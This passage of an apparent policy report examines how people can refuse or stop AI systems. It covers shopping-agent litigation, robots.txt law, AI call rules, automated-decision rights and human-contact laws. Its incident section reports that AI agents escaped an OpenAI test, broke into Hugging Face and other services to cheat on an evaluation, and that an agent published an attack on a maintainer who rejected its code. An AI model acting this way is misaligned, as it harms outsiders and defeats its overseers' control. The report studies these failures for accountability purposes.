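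Perplexity asked the lower court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about work done by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had cut part of the complaint but allowed the claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

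A claim that survives this stage could succeed if Amazon proves the facts it alleges. The surviving claims may matter because of the August decision. If the assistant on an iPhone reaches Amazon through Perplexity's servers, Perplexity could not rely on the fact it won on in the appeal. An employee who logs in to Amazon to test the assistant is a person, so the argument that a tool cannot access a computer would not cover her visits.

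### Whether an exclusion file has legal force

Amazon refused Perplexity's assistant by notifying the company directly. Most site owners refuse only through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The file has little legal force of its own in the United States.

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, sued OpenAI in 2025 and alleged that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files. This claim relied on a part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A password is such a measure, because a reader cannot normally get in without it. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed the claim because a robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay out and does not block them. He compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign. Ziff Davis could still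 pursue its claims that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying its articles.

Under this ruling, the statute doesn't help owners who rely on an exclusion file, the cheapest and most widely understood form of refusal. Owners who can pay for a real barrier may have a claim against anyone who breaks it. An exclusion file may still be useful as evidence in other kinds of case, because it shows that the owner refused and that the crawler's operator could have known.

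Stronger barriers may also help owners pursue the intermediaries that collect pages for AI companies. Reddit has sued several data collectors, alleging that they got round Google's technical protections to copy Reddit posts from search results. It has also sued Perplexity as an alleged customer. In December 2026 a New York judge largely refused to dismiss the case against one of the collectors, Oxylabs. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that neither Oxylabs's legitimate customers nor its base in Lithuania excused it. That would matter to owners who discover from their logs that a foreign contractor is visiting their site.

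The European Union gives a machine-readable refusal more legal weight. Under Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. A machine-readable reservation is an appropriate way to do this for online material. If the use is reserved, a company needs a licence or another exception to copy the work. Research organisations have their own exception and may mine the material despite a reservation.

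The directive does not mention robots.txt, and national courts have been strict about what counts as a valid reservation. In 2024 an Amsterdam court considered Dutch news sites whose robots.txt files barred certain AI crawlers by name. It held that this was not a valid reservation against a news-monitoring company whose crawler the files did not name. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg considered a picture agency whose terms of use banned automated copying in plain language. It held that the ban was not machine-readable in 2021, when the copying took place, because software at the time could not understand it.

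The AI Act builds on the directive by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, to respect other widely used machine-readable signals, and to name a contact to whom rights holders can complain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta declined, but the Act's requirement still applies to it.

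This comes closest to giving an exclusion file authority, but it covers only some uses and some owners. The reservation concerns copying for analysis, so it would not stop an agent from placing an order, and it is doubtful whether it covers every page that a chatbot opens for a reader. The right to make the reservation belongs to the copyright holder, but only the site's operator can edit robots.txt, so an illustrator whose portfolio is on someone else's platform cannot add her reservation to the file herself. A shop owner can edit her own site's file, but she has no copyright in the prices she may want to protect.

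### Sites that block agents themselves

On Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had announced that month. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed", Constantin reports. Perplexity's victory the month before did not prevent the block, because the Ninth Circuit had only refused to order Perplexity to stay off Amazon's site and had not required Amazon to admit any agent.

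Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so customers see products that are not based on their history. This last complaint is about how Amazon sells, and some customers may see avoiding personalisation as a reason to use an agent.

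Banks have a stronger security argument, because a mistaken transfer does more damage than a mistaken grocery order. Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer of JPMorgan Chase, said in October that some agents move money by logging in with details customers have shared and reading the screen. The bank blocks these methods where it can. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports his warning that customers who hand over their details could be responsible for what the agent does. They might therefore have to bear losses from its mistakes.

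Other companies mainly require agents to have permission. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that buy on someone's behalf unless eBay has approved them. Delta has no connection for outside agents to book flights on its website, but did not confirm whether it deliberately blocks any.

Some sites block agents they want to let in. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, but its checks for human visitors interrupted Muse, which Walmart said was unintentional. The property site Zillow says its defences against scraping sometimes catch agents it permits. A common cause is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle or hidden test meant to tell people from programs. It reacts to automated behaviour and cannot detect whether the site's owner approves of the program.

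Such accidents cost sites sales and make deliberate refusals harder to recognise. A developer whose agent often meets a CAPTCHA on a partner's site will want to teach the agent to get past it. The agent will then use the same skill to enter sites whose owners meant to keep it out. A plain statement that the agent is unwelcome, like Amazon's, avoids this confusion. Signed requests could also help by letting a site admit a partner's agent without testing whether it is human.

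Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has tried to give agents an approved way to place orders. Its checkout tools let compatible agents fill in details and submit an order once the buyer has confirmed it. If a step requires proof of identity, the agent hands control back to the buyer, so a shop can accept orders from agents without letting them handle the most sensitive part of the sale.

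Cloudflare's September default for new domains affects shops less than newspapers, because it blocks agents only on pages with advertisements. A shop's checkout page usually has none, so an agent could still buy shoes there but not read an article on a newspaper's site. The default still admits search crawlers, and site owners can change it, as Engadget notes.

### Users' choice and platforms' control

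Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison has some force because a customer may blame the restaurant when an app brings cold food to the wrong address, just as a shop may have to handle the return when an agent orders the wrong size.

But Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites. A brand that does not want Buy for Me on its website is in much the same position as Amazon is with Comet. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but its commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence of them.

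Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity for reasons that go beyond shopping. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a joint brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that users operate the tool, so Perplexity does not access Amazon. A browser maker has an interest in that principle because it would not want to be held responsible for every site its users visit. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in another brief that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalists and researchers, according to Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). For example, a reporter checking whether a shop charges some customers more may need software that collects prices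 from many accounts, and the shop would want to refuse that software.

Goldman argues that website operators need the power to keep out hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they need. If every website could create legal barriers through its terms, people would risk liability by visiting a site without checking whether they were allowed to.

Amazon asks agents to identify themselves and also to leave when it refuses them. Requiring only the first could settle part of the dispute without giving either side everything it wants. Users' freedom to choose a tool is an argument against making agents leave, but it doesn't seem to require the tool to pose as a person. If agents had to identify themselves, a shop could at least watch for mistakes and fraud, and the argument about when it may refuse them could continue openly. However, as with signed requests, a dominant shop could use the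 information against rivals' agents.

A large company can enforce a refusal much more easily than a small one. Amazon could assign employees to detect an agent that did not identify itself, and pay lawyers in two courts. The owner of a small shop may not notice the agent at all. If she does, she may have spent too little on the problem to reach the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, in which case she could not bring the claim that Amazon brought. She also loses relatively more sales by blocking agents. A shopper whose agent cannot get into Amazon may well go there herself, but an agent that cannot get into a small shop will probably buy from another one.

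## Statutes, complaints and surveys: opting out and reaching a human

A shop that wants to keep agents out can refuse them on its website, but someone who answers an AI sales call, or whose loan application goes to an algorithm, has to rely mainly on statutes. These may let her refuse contact, object to a decision that a machine made alone, or speak to a human. A company can respect one of these rights and ignore the others. For example, a bank might stop calling her but still let software reject her loan. It might also let her speak to an employee who cannot change the software's decision.

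### Refusing calls from an AI voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a US law from 1991, forbids most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. Since the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices, the ban has covered calls from AI agents. FCC rules require written consent for sales calls. For other calls, such as a reminder from a dentist, giving the company your number usually counts as consent.

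She can withdraw her consent by "any reasonable method" that makes her wishes clear, according to Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates*. Telling the agent to stop calling should therefore be enough, and the company must then comply within ten business days. MS Law Group's *Delayed Again* reports that most of the rules on withdrawing consent have been in force since 11 April 2025.

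The exception is the "revoke-all" rule, under which a refusal of one type of call would also cover a company's calls about unrelated matters. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Further Extends Effective Date for TCPA Revoke-All Rule* (2026) reports that the FCC has postponed the rule until 31 January 2027 while it considers changing it. A decent argument for changing it is that someone who replies STOP to a marketing message may still want fraud alerts from the same bank. But Mondaq's *FCC Extends Revoke All Consent Rule Effective Date* describes a second proposal, which would let companies designate how people must withdraw consent. A company might then insist on a web form and disregard what someone had told its agent on the telephone.

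FCC rules also let the recipient end an AI sales call in progress. Within two seconds of saying who is calling, the system must offer an opt-out that works by voice or key press. If she uses it, the system must add her number to the company's do-not-call list and hang up immediately. As written, the rules meet all five conditions for countermand power. She could already hang up, so the main benefit is that the company must keep a record of her refusal.

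People can enforce the TCPA without waiting for a regulator. A recipient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or for her actual loss if that is greater, and a court may triple the award if the company broke the law wilfully or knowingly. Ten unlawful calls could cost a company between $5,000 and $15,000, even if the recipient lost no money. Companies also cannot easily blame a supplier. Compliance Hub, a website for compliance staff, warns that a company that buys a list of sales leads inherits any defects in the consent those people gave.

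In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing TCPA suits need not follow the FCC's reading of the law. A company could now argue that a voice able to hold a conversation is not "artificial", though that would stretch the ordinary meaning of the word. Fraudsters who conceal their identity are a bigger problem. The consent rules cover only calls a company makes, so they do not help a customer who rings her bank and gets a bot.

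### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Telling callers to stop works against one company at a time, but a browser can send the same refusal to every website its user visits. Browsers have used two signals for this, both aimed at companies that track people or sell their data. Do Not Track added the line "DNT: 1" to each page request, and Global Privacy Control adds "Sec-GPC: 1". The two are almost identical technically, so comparing them is a fairly good way to see what a statute adds.

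Privacy researchers proposed the Do Not Track browser signal in 2009, and the main browsers soon offered it. No US law required websites to obey it. Advertisers and privacy groups could not agree on what the signal prohibited. When Microsoft turned it on by default in 2012, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed the user's own choice. From 2014 California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

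The group drafting a standard for Do Not Track closed in 2019 without finishing. Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser that year because trackers could use the signal as one more detail for recognising the users who had asked not to be tracked.

The Global Privacy Control signal appeared in 2020, after California had given consumers a right to stop businesses from selling their personal information. The state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a valid use of that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle accusations by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. From 1 January 2027 California will require browsers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal, so users will no longer need to find a suitable browser or extension.

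The statute gave the signal a definite meaning and made it expensive to ignore. It also made the signal narrower than Do Not Track was supposed to be, because a business that receives it may still collect data for its own use. Existing law can sometimes be enough. In 2023 a Berlin court held, in a case against LinkedIn, that Do Not Track could count as a valid objection under European data protection law, but by then the industry had largely abandoned Do Not Track. A signal that refused AI agents would probably need a similar law that defined which agents and actions it covered.

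### Article 22 and the credit-scoring cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, deals with automated decisions in Article 22. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is a standard example. The article allows such decisions in three cases:

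- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. These exceptions cover a lot of ordinary business, so the article often gives people only an appeal after an automated decision has been made.

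Companies can also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing a decision between them. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked for details, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, she might have had no protection under Article 22 from either company. The court also read the article as a prohibition that applies even if nobody has objected.

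The SCHUFA ruling leaves room for argument about how strongly a lender relies on a score. A lender whose staff regularly approve people with poor scores could say that the score is only one consideration. An applicant cannot see how other applications turned out, so she would have trouble disproving this.

The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but supplying a copy of the formula is not. A company that claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may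 see. An explanation makes an appeal more useful, since it is hard to contest a score without knowing what lowered it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that the contract exception could apply even where a human could have made the decision. The change would settle in companies' favour an old argument about what "necessary" means in that exception.

### One refused loan, step by step

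Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for €6,000 to replace her car.

1. The lender's software asks a credit agency for her score.
2. The agency's software returns a low score, and the lender's software refuses the loan within seconds.
3. The lender tells her about the refusal. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment.
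4. She asks what lowered her score and learns that the agency has linked her to an unpaid debt of the previous tenant at her address.
5. She sends proof that the debt isn't hers and asks for a person to review the refusal.
6. An employee looks at the proof and either approves the loan or confirms the refusal. If the employee confirms it, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

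A human first becomes involved at step 6, after the refusal has taken effect. The woman who was refused has been without the money since step 2, and if she needed the car to start a job, she may have lost the job by the time the employee apologises. The right to human intervention may eventually correct the mistake, but here it fails the condition that a stop must take effect in time.

Regulators enforce these rules. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company about €492,000 because it had automatically refused credit cards to people with good credit records and then failed to explain the refusals properly. The fine gives other lenders a reason to comply, but it does not go to the applicants.

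Some laws involve a human before any appeal. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI refuse treatment as medically unnecessary; only a licensed clinician may do so. Having a human decide every refusal is slower and more expensive than reviewing only those that are appealed, and is easiest to justify where a wrong refusal does damage that a later review cannot repair.

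### California's opt-out from automated decisions

California's wider rules on automated decision-making let people opt out before the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the CPPA, the state's privacy agency. National Law Review explains that the rules cover significant decisions in areas such as employment, finance, housing and education. A business must tell people that it uses the technology and put a link on its website labelled "Opt-Out of Automated Decision-Making Technology", according to Lowenstein's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*. Someone who uses the link in time should get a decision made by a person.

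The exceptions remove much of this right. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that a business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. A business also need not offer it for admissions, hiring or assigning work, provided its system does not unlawfully discriminate. Many businesses will presumably prefer appeals because they are cheaper. If 1,000 people apply for flats and software rejects 200, all 1,000 could have opted out in advance, but at most 200 have a reason to appeal.

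Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the rules do not apply if a human is sufficiently involved in the decision. Under the regulations, that person must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision, so an employee who routinely approves outputs without reviewing them would not qualify.

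Moving to California might do little for the woman who wanted a car loan, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of what a bank collects from loan applicants. Federal credit law would entitle her to the specific reasons for the refusal, but not to a human review.

### Laws that give customers access to a person

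Since August 2026, EU law has generally required that customers be told when they are talking to a bot, but they may still have no way to reach a human. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) found that EU consumers had no general right to insist on a human. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which has applied since 19 June 2026, gives them that right for financial services sold at a distance.

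If a company sells through online tools such as chatbots, the directive (Council of the EU, 2023) lets a customer request and obtain human intervention before she signs a contract. After signing, she has this right only "in justified cases", for example when she renews a contract or gets into serious difficulty. The help must be in the same language as the pre-contract information, and in a dispute the company must prove it complied.

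This right appears in an article about explaining contracts, so the employee has to explain the product but need not reconsider the bank's refusal to offer it. The directive's right of withdrawal is stronger in one respect, because the customer doesn't need the company's agreement. A customer whom a chatbot has persuaded to buy an insurance policy can usually cancel within 14 days, without paying a penalty or giving a reason. The right of withdrawal does not cover products whose price follows the financial markets, such as shares, or travel policies lasting less than a month.

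Spain's Law 10/2025 goes much further (BOE, 2025). It covers large companies in most industries, and companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy and passenger transport. These companies may not rely on bots alone for customer service. A customer talking to a bot must be able to ask for a person at any moment, and companies must answer 95 per cent of these requests within three minutes "on average". If she is dissatisfied with the person, she can ask for a supervisor. The company may not cut her off because she has waited too long.

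The phrase "on average" makes the three-minute standard ambiguous. If half of a company's customers reach a person in 10 seconds and the other half wait five minutes, the average is 2 minutes 35 seconds, and the company could claim to have met the standard.

The Spanish law also lets an electricity customer temporarily halt a planned disconnection by disputing the reason for it. The company generally may not disconnect her until it has given her a reasoned reply. This applies whether software or a person ordered the disconnection, and the company does not have to agree with her first. The law makes exceptions for safety and for industries with their own rules. Banks, for instance, mainly follow separate rules that ban bot-only service on the telephone and online but set no limit in minutes.

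The Spanish law firm Monlex (2026) notes that the law entered into force on 28 December 2025 and that companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, so evidence of its effect won't be available until 2027.

The United States has proposals instead. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it never issued the rule. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a human in the United States on request. The bill is also meant to protect American jobs.

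The laws differ widely in how quickly a company must act and what it risks if it doesn't.

| Law | When a human becomes available | Time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | After an automated decision, on request | One month to respond, or up to three in complex cases | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Before a contract, and afterwards in justified cases | None in minutes or days | National fines, with no amount in the directive |
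| Spain's Law 10/2025 | At any point in a call or chat | Three minutes for 95% of requests, "on average" | General consumer-law fines, normally €150 to €1 million |
| California's automated-decision rules | Before the decision by opt-out, or afterwards by appeal | 15 business days to stop processing after a late opt-out | Up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional |

### Complaints, waiting times and surveys

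The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* estimated that 37 per cent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in the previous year. It quoted complaints from customers stuck in what the agency called "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. These complaints show how customers get stuck, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because people who solve their problem quickly do not write to a regulator, and neither do many of those who give up.

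Waits are better measured for ordinary telephone queues. Britain's National Audit Office found that callers to the tax authority, HMRC, spent a combined 798 years on hold in 2022–23. A parliamentary committee later reported that HMRC had cut off nearly 44,000 callers in 2023–24 after they had waited 70 minutes. These callers had a number for reaching human staff, but too few staff were there to answer. A right to speak to a person would have the same problem if companies could satisfy it by putting people in a queue, which is why Spain's time limit matters. Spanish companies will also have to publish yearly service audits, which should provide the first good figures on how long customers take to get past a bot.

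Surveys suggest that many people would rather deal with a human than with AI. The business research company Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023 and found that 64 per cent would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. A 2023 Pew survey, cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), found that most Americans oppose letting AI make the final hiring decision, and that about two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make it. Yet the same paper cites surveys in which the share of US organisations using AI for personnel work rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025.

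It costs nothing to reject AI in a survey, so behaviour is better evidence where it is available.

### Job applicants who chose the AI

In the recruitment experiment in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), 78 per cent of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and a human recruiter made every hiring decision. The applicants chose only who would ask the questions, so someone could be happy to talk to the AI and still agree with the Americans in the surveys who did not want it to make the decision.

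Convenience probably mattered too. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants could book an AI interview sooner. Technical faults did disrupt about 7 per cent of the AI interviews. But choosing the AI did not put applicants at a disadvantage, since those whom the researchers assigned to it received more job offers than those assigned to a human.

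Being able to choose an interviewer can still hurt applicants. Those with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). An employer who noticed this could treat the choice as a sign of weakness. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up study by Jabarian and Reshidi that used the experiment's data to model the effect on applicants. Weaker applicants ended up worse off than under random assignment when employers took the choice into account, though applicants as a group gained when employers ignored it.

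These results come from a model, and nobody has shown that employers do this. But they identify a penalty that a right to choose a human would need to prevent. A law could prevent it by requiring the employer to hide the applicant's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision.

### Whether the reviewer can change anything

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites two studies in which applicants rejected by AI reacted more favorably to the employer when a manager's review followed. Their improved reactions do not show that the manager corrected any mistakes.

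*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 oversight policies and gives reasons to doubt that human reviewers will do what the policies expect. Some of the policies prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require the human's involvement to be meaningful. Green compared these expectations with experiments on how people use algorithmic advice.

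People did badly at the tasks the policies assign to them. They tended to defer to the algorithm, and when they overruled it, they often made the decision less accurate. Explanations of how the algorithm reached its results did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust bad advice more. When a flawed system causes harm, officials and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

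Green did not observe the 41 policies in operation, so his conclusion depends on how well the experiments resemble the real jobs. But courts have found human reviews that did as little as he feared. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

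Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks and permission to act on it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault once made the system show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had spoken to the caller, could look up the family's records and were allowed to override the score, in some cases with a supervisor's approval.

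An appeal gives a reviewer similar advantages, because the person appealing can point to the mistake. The woman who wanted a car loan sends proof that the debt belongs to someone else, so the employee does not have to spot the error among thousands of correct refusals. The employee still needs time to read the proof and authority to approve the loan.

Few people appeal when Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans mostly for older Americans, refuse to approve treatment, but most appeals at least partly succeed. The health research organisation KFF found that the plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Not all of the refusals involved software, and people probably appealed in the stronger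 cases. But appeals reversed fewer than one in ten of all refusals, and many patients with good cases may never have appealed.

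## Incident reports: what affected outsiders could do

People affected by an AI agent may not know that it has done anything until its owner tells them, unlike patients appealing against a health plan's decision, who know that the plan has refused them. The records of several incidents from 2026 are detailed enough to show when outsiders found out, whom they could contact and whether they could stop what the agent was doing.

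### Hugging Face

The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July and spread through its systems over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to monitoring software that uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones. The company apparently noticed the break-in on Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

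Hugging Face's staff had no known operator to contact. They expelled the agents, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement. When the company publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model was used in the attack.

The defenders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they did not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which a small business would have found much harder to do.

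OpenAI missed the connection even after Hugging Face's announcement. The table follows the dates in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Does not know where its agents are | Finds the intruders and shuts them out |
| 16 July | – | Announces the break-in |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data | – |
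| 19 July | Receives an alert about activity in its own network | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | – |

The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* dates the first contact between the companies to around 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. The accounts are compatible if Wolf did not count a customer's enquiry as contact. OpenAI told the reporters that their story contained inaccuracies but did not say what they were.

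If the agents had carried an identifier, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI a week earlier, but agents that have broken out of a test are unlikely to identify their owner afterwards.

Hugging Face's defenders deserve much of the credit for ending the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that they had stopped the activity on their systems. They may also have been lucky, because the attack had probably begun to decline before anyone at Hugging Face intervened. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but that activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators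 the investigators identified, and the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted.

The timing limited the damage but did not prevent it. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to cheat on. But they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and no defence could get those copies back.

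Stopping the agents at OpenAI took longer. OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 20 July, a week after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. It ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached anyone else. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and later found that one of them would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.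 The company most at risk knew about none of this and had no chance to object.

### Outsiders who learned from the owner

Other people affected by the same events did not have Hugging Face's monitoring. The agents also used accounts on four other services, with login details they had found exposed online. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly. An account holder who had not noticed the activity therefore depended on OpenAI to find it and on the service to tell them.

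CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had already hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, before the July attack. OpenAI's own report describes agents using six exposed user credentials on 26 May, though the company found no evidence of a link to the July attack. News coverage of the May activity appeared in September, almost four months later.

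The same problem affected a government in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files at Services Australia, which runs the country's welfare and health payments. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the agent opened the files.

The delay had two parts. OpenAI first failed to notice what its agent had done, and better monitoring could have shortened that period. After finding out, it took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell the government. A legal deadline for notifying affected outsiders could shorten the second part, even where an owner's monitoring is poor, if the deadline is counted from when the owner finds out.

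By September the Australian government could no longer refuse the agent access to the files or ask anyone to interrupt it. It could still close the gap that had let the agent in, demand to know what the agent had read and ask OpenAI to delete any copies. These remedies are useful, but the last two depend on OpenAI's records and cooperation. If the files contained personal information, the people concerned were in a weaker position than the government, because they needed both OpenAI and the government to tell them what had happened.

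Services Australia presumably had the legal right to block an intruder and staff who could do so, but the agency could not block this agent because nobody there knew about it.

Criminal law is another possible remedy for outsiders, though it will rarely stop an agent in time. Schneier asks why the US government has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The student who released it was convicted. One difficulty with a case against OpenAI is that the Act punishes intentional access, and OpenAI says it did not intend its agents to leave the test. A prosecution might still make developers more careful, but only the government can decide to bring one.

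### Maintainers who refused an agent's code

Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone may use, are in a stronger position because they decide which proposed changes to accept. An agent can write a change and argue for it, but it normally cannot add it to the official version without a maintainer's approval.

During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agents pressed a real maintainer to accept their code, and the maintainer rejected it. The refusal alone kept the code out, whatever the agents had been told to achieve, and the maintainer did not need to find out who was running them.

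Refusing had worse consequences for Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a contribution from an AI agent because the project requires a human to take responsibility for new code. The agent then published an article attacking him by name. Shambaugh wrote on his blog that the agent had accused him of gatekeeping and speculated about his motives, apparently to shame him into accepting the code.

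Shambaugh knew about the agent from the start, and his decision about the code held, but he had much less power over the article. He did not know who owned the agent, so he could not ask the owner to take the article down, and he could not tell whether the owner had ordered the attack or was unaware of it. He responded publicly and asked the owner to come forward. The agent later posted an apology, but an apology cannot undo an accusation that people have already read or copied.

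This case fails the fifth condition for countermand power, that a good-faith refusal should carry no penalty. Shambaugh faced a public attack, though not a fine or the loss of his position. A volunteer who expects such an attack every time he rejects an agent may start accepting poor code or stop volunteering. He could reduce the risk by using a project's automatic rules to reject any agents they can detect.

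Neither maintainer gave in, which may make refusal look more reliable than it is. A maintainer who does give in to a persistent agent has little reason to write about it, and may never learn that the contributor was an agent.

### Private messages on Signal

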